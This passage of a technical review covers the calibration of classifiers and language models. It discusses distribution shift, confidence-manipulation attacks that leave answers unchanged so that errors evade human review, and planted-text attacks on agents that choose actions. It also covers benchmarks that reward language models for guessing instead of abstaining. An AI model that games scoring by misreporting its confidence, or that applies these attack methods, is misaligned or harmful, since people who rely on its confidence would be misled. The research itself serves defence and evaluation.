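Before scaling, the network seems to become better calibrated on damaged photos, but after scaling it seems to become worse. In both cases its confidence fell by a little more than half as much as its accuracy, so it responded equally poorly to the damage. Before scaling, its confidence happened to start out too low by about the amount needed to offset this difference, but that amount would be wrong under milder or heavier damage. Label smoothing had the same effect in the experiments of Minderer and colleagues.

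Similarly, all four corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried made EVA's ECE worse than no correction at the two highest severities. Temperature scaling added 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 at severity 5. Correction also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift. ConvNeXt improved there but got worse on ImageNet-A, while ResNet and ViT improved on both.

The direction of the correction probably explains much of this. Shift pushes models towards overconfidence, so a correction that lowers confidence should still help on shifted data, while one that raises it can do harm. Recalibration lowered the confidence of the older, overconfident models and raised that of the newer ones. Graph networks, which classify items using the links between them, may have the same problem as EVA. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026),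 they are often underconfident on familiar data, and temperature scaling fails for them when the data shift.

A fairer comparison first recalibrates every model on familiar data, so that none starts with an advantage, and then measures ECE on shifted data. When Hekler and colleagues did this, the newer models still had a lower ECE than the older ones on the two collections of real photos, and their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy. So the falling ECE was mostly a cancellation, but the newer models also responded somewhat better to shift, which supports the view that good training helps.

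It is less clear how far that support extends. Hekler and colleagues started with ImageNet weights and adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions and retinal scans. On all four tasks, the convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were more accurate and better calibrated than the transformers (ViT and BEiT). On ImageNet, by contrast, ViT was better calibrated than ConvNeXt before correction. When they damaged the skin photos, every model's ECE rose along with its error rate, including ConvNeXt's and BEiT's. They conclude that the unusual behaviour on ImageNet came from training on huge numbers of similar images, not from the architecture.

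Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling. That seems reasonable for familiar data and mild shifts, but their results on ImageNet-A are a reason for caution about more severe shifts.

### Clouds over satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. About half had trained on satellite or aerial images and most of the others on ordinary photos. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a simple classifier on its features, and fitted temperatures on 400 clean images. Then they added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to test images from four datasets.

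On clean images, the satellite encoders and the others were almost equally accurate, at about 84%, and had an ECE of 3 to 4%. Average accuracy fell to 34% at the middle cloud severity and 15% at the highest. Temperature scaling changed the satellite encoders' average ECE at the middle severity from 40.0% to 40.3%. This is expected, because models with so little calibration error on clean images need a temperature close to 1, which barely changes their confidence at any cloud severity.

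Results on clean images were also a poor guide to which encoder to choose. The encoders' ECE rankings on clean and moderately cloudy images were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.07 (1 means the rankings agree fully, and about 0 means they are unrelated).

The satellite encoders were trained on relevant data, but they had a higher average ECE than the encoders trained on ordinary photos at every severity of every corruption. Lehmann and colleagues found that the satellite encoders' features changed less when the images were damaged, which may have kept their confidence high. They also note that training on ordinary photos often includes blurred and recoloured copies, while satellite training relies more on cropping, flipping and masking, so the kinds of variation in the training may matter too. The two groups of encoders also differed in size and architecture, so the study can't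 isolate the cause.

Building uncertainty into the model gave mixed results. Ensembles of five helped somewhat at the middle cloud severity, but they raised the ECE of one encoder, Prithvi, by 2.7 points at the highest severity. These ensembles were probably weaker than those of 2019 because all five members used the same fixed features and differed only in their final layers. If clouds make the features misleading, all five classifiers are likely to make the same mistakes.

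A Gaussian-process layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. The extra calibration error on clean images may well be underconfidence, since the layer tends to produce lower confidence. If so, part of its gain under cloud comes from the same cancellation as in the ImageNet models. Xie and colleagues report that their early-anchoring method had a lower ECE than most other methods at every severity of damage to CIFAR images, but the comparison again doesn't include a recalibrated network.

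Passing uncertain cases to a person also offered little protection. Lehmann and colleagues dropped the least confident 10% of answers and found that the gain in accuracy shrank to zero as the damage grew. Part of this decline is arithmetic, since dropping 10% of answers can raise accuracy by at most 9 points when it starts at 84%, but by less than 2 when it starts at 15%. A measure that compares the ranking of answers with an ideal ranking avoids this problem, and it also got much worse, rising from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle cloud severity (zero is ideal).

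### Prediction sets under shift

Long and colleagues measured how the coverage of conformal prediction changes when new cases come from a different population. They calibrated on 1,000 clean ImageNet photos with a target of 90% and tested on damaged ones. Coverage was 87% under the mildest noise and 50% under the most severe.

Conformal prediction can correct for covariate shift if the importance weights are known. Long and colleagues study another approach, in which the user sets limits on how much the scores may change. The score is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A share $\rho$ of scores may change by any amount, and every other score may rise by at most $\eta$. For a 90% target, the method takes the threshold that would give coverage of 90% plus $\rho$ on clean data, to make up for the scores that can change freely, then adds $\eta$ to cover the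 others. A stricter version also raises the threshold to allow for an unlucky calibration set.

With $\rho$ at 2% and $\eta$ at 0.002, the results for the mildest motion blur were as follows.

| Method | Coverage | Median labels per set, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 87.4% | 1.8 |
| Allowance for shift | 90.7% | 2.5 |
| Allowance for shift and unlucky calibration sets | 96.0% | 6.8 |

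The result in the middle row is partly by design, because Long and colleagues chose the budget so that this method would reach 90% at the lowest severity. The stricter version kept its guarantee at the two lowest severities for all three kinds of damage they tested. Every method degraded as the damage became more severe, since no fixed budget can cover an unlimited shift. Larger budgets also produce longer lists.

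They also predicted where vehicles would be six seconds later, using a circle as the prediction set. Circles calibrated on vehicles driving straight had a radius of 20 metres and contained only 67% of turning vehicles. Allowing for a shift in the data restored coverage to above 90%, with radii of 30 to 37 metres. A planner might find such large circles hard to use, but their size would show how uncertain the prediction is.

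Under shift, the guarantee depends on a number that the user has to supply and often can't check in advance. Still, unlike the other three views, this approach has the advantage of stating how large a shift the system should withstand. An ensemble may do better than a single network on damaged photos, but it comes with no stated limit on the shift it can handle.

### Corrections that depend on familiarity

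Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, give the correction one more piece of information besides the scores, which is how closely the network's internal features resemble those of objects it detected correctly in training. Their system finds cars, pedestrians and other objects around a vehicle. For temperature scaling, the temperature becomes

$$T(z) = T\,\bigl(1 + \gamma\tanh(s\,d(z))\bigr)$$

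where $z$ stands for the features of one detected object and $d(z)$ is their familiarity, measured in standard deviations from the average of the calibration set. The number $s$ determines how strongly familiarity matters, and $\gamma$ limits how far the temperature can move. Suppose $T = 1.5$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $s = -1$. An object of average familiarity with a logit of 3 gets a confidence of 88%. An object two standard deviations less familiar has a temperature of 2.2, so the same logit gives 79%.

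Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted these corrections on undamaged data and tested them on ten kinds of damage to camera images and laser scans. The table gives a version of ECE for object detection. The corrections shown use isotonic regression, fitted separately for each class of object.

| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, damaged | Laser, familiar | Laser, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 13.0% | 15.5% | 22.5% |
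| Isotonic regression | 3.0% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Isotonic regression with familiarity | 3.0% | 7.2% | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Most of the improvement on damaged data came from ordinary isotonic regression. The uncorrected detectors were overconfident, so lowering confidence on familiar data again helped on unfamiliar data too. Familiarity added only about 0.2 points of improvement. It helped more when the camera detector was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, where it cut the error from 5.1% to 3.6%. In the vehicle-position tests of Long and colleagues, calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore made almost no difference, so the same change of city can affect one model much more than another. In the detector experiments, ensembles were less accurate and slightly less well calibrated than a single detector on familiar data, because merging several networks' boxes was difficult in crowded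 scenes.

The gains may be small partly because the method learns the effect of familiarity from undamaged data, where even the least familiar objects are fairly ordinary, and then has to extrapolate to heavy snow or a faulty sensor. It also depends on the shift showing up in the features, and under label shift every object can look familiar while the probabilities are wrong. The satellite encoders may be difficult for a similar reason, since the ones that became most overconfident under cloud were often those whose features changed least.

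## Does calibration survive deliberate manipulation?

Bad weather or a new scanner changes images in ways that don't depend on the model's weaknesses. An attacker can choose the change that does the most damage, and a wrong answer isn't always the result most useful to the attacker.

Suppose software classifies 960 of 1,000 scans correctly and passes the 100 it is least confident about to a radiologist, including 30 of its 40 errors. An attacker then alters the scans so that the software becomes less confident in every correct answer and more confident in every wrong one. The radiologist now receives 100 scans that the software classified correctly, while all 40 errors go unchecked. The software's accuracy is still 96%, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the attack.

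Changing a model's confidence also takes a smaller perturbation than changing its answer. With two classes, 95% confidence corresponds to a difference of 2.9 between the logits. An attacker has to reduce that difference below 0 to flip the answer, but only to 2.2 to lower the confidence to 90%.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in bad loans without triggering an alarm based on accuracy. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) adds that operators may withdraw a model whose calibration suddenly worsens, so an attacker could shut down a service by damaging its model's calibration.

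A model's operator can also manipulate its uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution could make its model unsure about chosen groups of people and use that uncertainty as a pretext to turn them away, while accuracy stays high. The paper proposes a cryptographic audit of calibration error, but the audit can miss groups that its test data don't cover.

### Attacks on image classifiers

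Galil and El-Yaniv altered ImageNet photos to lower a network's confidence in its correct answers and raise it in its wrong ones, without changing any answer. One network, EfficientNet, kept its accuracy of 77.7%, but after the alterations, nearly all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were wrong. The alterations changed no pixel value by more than 0.5% of its range.

They also measured a network's error rate on the inputs where it doesn't abstain, averaged over all possible abstention rates. The table shows this average when the attacker has full access to the network.

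| Network | No attack | Changes up to 0.05% | Changes up to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7% | 27% | 56% |
| Ensemble of ten ResNet-50s | 6% | 13% | 51% |
| EfficientNet | 7% | 29% | 55% |
| EfficientNet trained partly on adversarial images | 7% | 14% | 57% |

Ensembles and training on adversarial images helped against the smaller changes but hardly at all against the larger ones. (The training method in the last row was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary photos, so it isn't a fair test of training designed for defence.) Monte Carlo dropout was vulnerable too, as was SelectiveNet, a design that learns when to abstain. For one version of SelectiveNet on CIFAR-10, the error rate among the answers it kept rose from 0.7% to 8.3%.

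An attacker without access to EfficientNet could raise its average error to 30% by using other networks in its place, though this took larger changes. The attack also requires the correct answers, which may be hard to get, but another accurate model could provide most of them. Someone attacking the lender may not need the correct answers, because they could raise the confidence of every approval.

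*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares four attacks that change a model's confidence without changing its answers. The results below are for a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 88% before and after the attacks. The attackers could see only the network's outputs.

| Attack | Average confidence | Expected calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 5% |
| Raise all confidences | 99.6% | 12% |
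| Lower all confidences | 47% | 54% |
| Move confidences to random targets | 51% | 56% |
| Lower for right answers, raise for wrong ones | 50% | 61% |

Raising every confidence to 100% would only bring the ECE up to the network's error rate, here 12%. The combined attack can go much further. If a share $q$ of answers is right and there are $K$ classes, the attacker can at most push the wrong answers to a confidence of 1 and the right ones down to $1/K$, so the largest possible ECE is

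$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \tfrac{q}{K}$$

For this network, that is 99%.

A low ECE doesn't rule out an attack. Obadinma and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which were underconfident on all three datasets before the attack. Raising all the confidences lowered the ECE each time, in one case from 14% to 8%. A team monitoring ECE would have seen an improvement while the system became less able to flag doubtful cases.

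Software that detects adversarial images didn't reliably catch these attacks. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, one detector scored 100 on CIFAR-100 against an ordinary attack that changes answers, but only 52 against a version that raised confidence. Some attacks on traffic-sign images were still easy to detect, so how hard they are to detect depends on the data and the attack.

### Do the findings hold for newer systems?

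Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. They tested four models that answer questions about images, using three benchmarks and seven ways of measuring each model's confidence. They changed each pixel value by at most 3% of its range and required the model's full written answer to stay identical.

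Before the attack, a typical confidence measure gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 72 to 83% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. After the attack, it did so at most 9% of the time. The rate fell below the 50% expected by chance in 83 of the 84 tests.

An attacker who doesn't know the right answers can lower high confidence scores and raise low ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the confidence measures, and the ranking again fell below chance for every model and benchmark. This is expected, because completely reversing a ranking that is right 78% of the time makes it right 22% of the time.

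They also set a confidence threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 85% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected, and it became less accurate than a system that never abstains. Checking the answers with a separate model helped only when the attacker had no access to it.

So the 2021 findings hold for much newer models. But the four models had only 2 to 12 billion parameters, and the attackers had full access to them, so the experiment doesn't show how easily an outsider could do the same to a leading commercial model. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) adapts the attacks to graph networks, where they change the links between items.

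Language models can also state their confidence in words, such as "80% sure". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that typos, synonyms and added phrases could reduce the average stated confidence by up to 30%. The answers often changed as well, so an accuracy test might have caught these attacks. The paper tested Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

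*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) tests models that choose actions after reading a page in which an attacker has planted text. Good calibration on clean pages did not carry over to these pages. ECE ranged from 7% to 53% across eight combinations of model and planted text, and was above 38% in six. In one condition, accuracy was 37% and average confidence was 76%. This attack targets the choice of action, and the models' confidence didn't fall enough to reveal the errors.

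Prediction sets have the same two weaknesses as confidence scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes to inputs can drastically reduce coverage, because the altered inputs no longer come from the same population as the calibration set. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets larger, so the model appears more uncertain than it should.

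### Training on attacked images

Recalibration on clean data offers almost no protection against attacks. In experiments by Obadinma and colleagues, the ResNet-50 with temperature scaling had an ECE of 3% before the combined attack and 64% after it. Temperature scaling divides every answer's score by the same number, so it can't restore the original order of the answers after an attacker has changed it.

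Adversarial training is the most common defence against attacks that change answers. It alters each training image to raise the network's loss, then trains the network to give the correct label anyway. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this minimises the worst-case loss without explicitly requiring calibration on altered inputs. Because log loss is a proper loss, the training might still produce good calibration on the altered images, but the network would then be underconfident on unaltered images, which are easier.

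*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov et al., 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same designs. The adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images. But the paper measures overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, which falls whenever a network becomes less confident about everything. If a network that is right 90% of the time lowers its confidence from 95% to 70% on every answer, it becomes less overconfident by this measure, but its ECE rises from 5% to 20%.

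Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on clean data, though they report an average ECE of 19% for these networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 67% for ordinary ones. The 67% figure is hard to accept, because an overconfident network's ECE can't exceed its error rate, and ordinary networks usually classify over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

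The protection also depended on the type of attack. Under the type commonly used in adversarial training, the trained networks' confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, but ordinary networks' confidence did not. Under a different type, the trained networks had no such advantage.

Emde and colleagues tried four attacks that targeted the confidence directly and left every answer unchanged. The last column gives the ECE under the most damaging attack.

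| Network | ECE, no attack | ECE, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 3.7% | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 9.0% | 13.5% |

In both cases the adversarially trained network was harder to disturb but started with a larger calibration error. On ImageNet, adversarial training seems worthwhile if attacks are likely. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated with or without an attack. Both adversarially trained networks seem to have been mostly underconfident, since an attack that only raised confidence improved their ECE, from 20.7% to 11.9% and from 9.0% to 0.9%.

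Obadinma and colleagues found the same pattern in three of the leading adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-100. The networks' ECE rose from 14 to 19% before the combined attack to 21 to 25% after it. They also classified only 62 to 69% of images correctly, compared with 88% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, propose also training the network on examples where it is underconfident, which at least addresses the right error. Obadinma and colleagues instead tried raising low confidences after training. This kept the ResNet-50's ECE at 22% under attack, because most of its answers were right and deserved more confidence. But the adjustment appears to keep the answers in the same order of confidence, so it wouldn't help a system find the errors that the attacker had moved to the top.

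### Softer labels for easily attacked images

In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used attacks to identify inputs that warrant less confidence. They measured how much each image had to be altered to change the network's answer, then sorted the images by that amount into ten equal groups. Networks were generally most overconfident on the images easiest to attack, although the easiest group on ImageNet was fairly well calibrated.

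Their training method is label smoothing with a different strength for each group. After each pass through the data, it compares confidence with accuracy on held-out images from the same group. If confidence is too high, it lowers the target probability of the correct class for that group's training images.

On CIFAR-10, the method's ECE was 0.6%, compared with 2.5% for ordinary training, 1.1% for plain label smoothing and 0.8% for temperature scaling. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was 6.4%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary training and 10.1% for plain label smoothing. An ensemble of five ordinary networks did about as well on the damaged images, at 6.5%, but needs five times as much computation to make predictions.

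Qin and colleagues tested the method on clean and accidentally damaged images, not against attacks on confidence. Their results support using it to improve calibration, but aren't evidence that it protects against an attacker.

### What a certificate promises

A defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one. Emde and colleagues therefore calculate limits on how bad calibration can get under any change up to a stated size $R$. They assume two guarantees for each input $x_n$ and every change $\gamma$ with $\|\gamma\| \le R$:

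$$F(x_n + \gamma) = F(x_n) \qquad\text{and}\qquad l_n \le z(x_n + \gamma) \le u_n$$

Here $F$ is the answer and $z$ is its confidence. The first guarantee means that the answer can't change, and the second keeps the confidence between $l_n$ and $u_n$. Under these assumptions, the Brier score of the answers, counted as right or wrong, is at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\right]$$

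In the worst case, an attack gives every right answer its lowest permitted confidence and every wrong answer its highest. Suppose a model is right on eight of ten answers and gives each 80% confidence, and the certificate keeps each confidence between 70% and 90%. The Brier score is 0.16 without an attack and at most 0.234 with one. The ECE could rise from 0 to 0.42 if the attack moved every right answer to 70% and every wrong one to 90%.

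ECE is harder to bound than the Brier score in general, because underconfidence in right answers partly cancels overconfidence in wrong answers in the same group. Take one right answer whose confidence can vary from 60% to 80% and one wrong answer whose confidence can vary from 55% to 65%. The Brier score is highest when the right answer is at 60% and the wrong answer is at 65%, but if the groups are 10 points wide, both answers share a group and the ECE is only 0.125. Moving the wrong answer to 59% puts it in a different group and raises the ECE to 0.495. Emde and colleagues use a numerical solver to search for the confidences that give the highest ECE. The solver may not find the true maximum, so their result for ECE is an estimate, whereas the Brier bound is exact for the given limits.

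The two guarantees come from adding random noise to many copies of each image and combining the network's answers, which makes the output change slowly as the image changes. Tests of the Brier bound used 100,000 noisy copies per image. The guarantees hold with high probability, and the calibration limits cover only the images whose answers can be certified.

The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The last column shows results for networks trained further on images altered to maximize the estimated worst-case ECE.

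| Largest change | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE, adversarial training | Worst ECE, with calibration attacks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The extra training helped with larger changes without reducing certified accuracy, but on ImageNet the gains were only 1 to 2 points. The limits are also loose. A change of 0.50 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photo alters each colour value by 0.9% of its range, yet the worst-case ECE at that size is already above 40%. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the earlier comparison could make a total change of about 1.7, larger than any in this table.

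Similar guarantees exist for prediction sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* enlarges the sets enough to keep their coverage under any change up to a chosen size. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) can instead leave the sets at their original size and calculate how far their coverage could fall.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training makes conformal prediction sets smaller, and therefore more useful. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that it does, while *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites evidence that it makes them larger, even on clean data.

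### Does robust accuracy bring robust calibration?

Robust accuracy doesn't guarantee robust calibration. An attacker who can't change a ten-class classifier's answer could still move its confidence anywhere from just above 10% to 100%, so certified calibration needs a separate limit on confidence.

Adversarial training seems to make confidence harder to manipulate, but its effect on calibration without an attack is disputed. *Beyond Accuracy: What Matters in Designing Well-Behaved Image Classification Models?* (2025) repeated the comparison of Grabinski and colleagues with a similar selection of models, and the adversarially trained ones again had a much lower ECE (9% versus 27%). But across a broader and more varied set of models, adversarial training made calibration worse. The apparent benefit therefore depends heavily on which ordinary models are used for comparison.

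Recalibrating an underconfident, adversarially trained network requires a temperature below 1, which also magnifies the effect of an attack on the logits. Suppose an attack reduces the difference between two logits from 1.0 to 0.7, which lowers the confidence from 73% to 67%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same attack lowers it from 88% to 80%. Some of the network's apparent stability may therefore come from its low confidence. A fair test of whether it can have both good calibration and stable confidence would recalibrate it before attacking it.

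## Do language models stay calibrated when trained to be right?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then train the base model to follow instructions and answer correctly, often with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The first stage minimises log loss, a proper loss, which gives some reason to expect the base model to be calibrated. The second stage often rewards only correctness, so a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer.

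### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to use its token probabilities. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the probabilities of A, B, C and D work like those of any classifier. Longer answers are harder, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all mean the same thing. A model that gives each of these wordings a probability of 30% is 90% sure that the answer is Paris.

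Someone can avoid this problem by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and using the largest group's share as the confidence. If 14 of 20 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. Generating 20 answers takes 20 times as much computation as generating one, and the method usually requires a second model to judge which answers mean the same thing.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes only one request and works when users can see only the text. The last option is a trained probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right. A probe requires access to the network and, for training, answers already marked right or wrong.

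These methods can give very different results for the same model. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning had usually determined the answer before the model wrote it, so the token probabilities were close to 100%. But the model was right only 63% of the time, which gave these probabilities an expected calibration error (ECE) of 36%. They still ranked a right answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, better than any other method in the comparison. Recalibration could probably have made them a much better measure of confidence.

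### Base models and what follows

According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reproduced in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), show that the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

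Multiple-choice questions test calibration only on single tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues asked when a base model should also be calibrated about the meaning of its answers, measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree. They start from the idea that a well-trained model has no easy way left to lower its loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where 70% of its answers agree. It could lower its log loss by making every wording of its most common answer slightly less likely on those questions.

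But a language model can make that change only through its token probabilities, starting with the first token. It therefore has to be able to predict, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to have each meaning, though it doesn't have to know which answer is correct. The prediction is easy when the model is asked for the capital of France, but in a long calculation it can't tell which number it will reach until it has done the work.

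The theory therefore predicts calibration for base models that answer in a word or a sentence, but not for models that write out their reasoning first or were trained with reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They compared base and instruction-trained models, each answering in one word, in a sentence, or after written reasoning. Only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated.

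The results agree well with the theory, but the theory is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues proved only weaker versions of the claims that training removes easy gains and that a model can make such gains if it can predict its own answer. Under the theory, nothing in pretraining guarantees that the other four combinations are calibrated, though they could be. The missing guarantee matters in practice because people mostly use models that have had further training, and often ones that reason before answering.

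### Calibrated text contains false statements

A calibrated base model will still make things up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, a theorem connects writing true statements with recognising them. Take a test with equal numbers of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, and count a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

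$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate on the test} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements the model could make. The last term, $\delta$, measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It takes the statements to which the model gives a high probability and compares their share of the training text with their share of the model's own text.

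For a birthday that never appears in the training text, the model can do little better than chance on the test, so the first term on the right is close to 100%. There are 364 false dates and two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", so the second term is about half a percent. If $\delta$ is small, the model will nearly always write a false date when it writes about such a birthday. Kalai and colleagues also show, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

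The theorem is about the text a model writes, not the confidence it reports, so it doesn't imply that honest confidence and truthful answers conflict. A model that names a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and if it reports a confidence of 0.3%, that report is calibrated. A model that says "I don't know" instead has a large $\delta$, because its text no longer resembles the training text, but it doesn't mislead anyone. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also notes that false statements aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain.

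### Why guessing pays

Further training could teach a model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the best strategy is to answer every question, even when the answer is unlikely to be right.

Now suppose that an error costs $L$ points and abstaining still earns 0. Answering pays on average if

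$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence is above 75%. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Penalties of 1 and 9 give thresholds of 50% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score it below an answer with factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose between models and training methods, so the incentive to guess affects the finished models even if a test was never used in training.

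Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The newer model, GPT-5-mini, was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. o4-mini has higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, it would score −56 points per 100 questions, compared with −5 for GPT-5-mini.

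### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", in which each question comes with its scoring rule so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. Under instructions that set no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its earlier disadvantage had come from abstaining more often rather than from a lack of knowledge.

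They then ran a larger test on four leading models in February 2026. They also tried a simple self-check, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives the average score per question on SimpleQA.

| Model | No rule stated, accuracy | With self-check | Penalty of 1 stated, score | With self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
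| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The self-check removes errors but also lowers accuracy, so it looks harmful under the usual scoring. With a stated penalty, it improves every model's score. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helps at a penalty of zero, but there they used a different version that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains.

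The models did abstain more when the stated penalty was higher, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the self-check, so they would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. This is good evidence that leading models are overconfident on obscure facts. It doesn't show how they would do on easier questions or with a search engine.

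People rarely tell a model how serious an error would be for them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may still guess in ordinary use. Calibration error doesn't measure this tendency to guess, since a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. The published results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, do include calibration error. In mid-2025, most models had an error above 70%, and all the reported accuracies were below 30%.

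### A reward for honest confidence

If a model reported an accurate probability, each user could apply their own threshold, and nobody would have to state a penalty in advance. Damani and colleagues try to train for this directly. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence:

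$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average score is then $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With a 60% chance, an honest report scores 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

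The squared error alone would have the opposite effect. A model that honestly reported 60% confidence would earn −0.24 on average, while one that gave a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, a perfect score.

### When a wrong answer earns more

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have this flaw. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $c$, and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. If honest reporting is optimal, a model with chance $p$ earns

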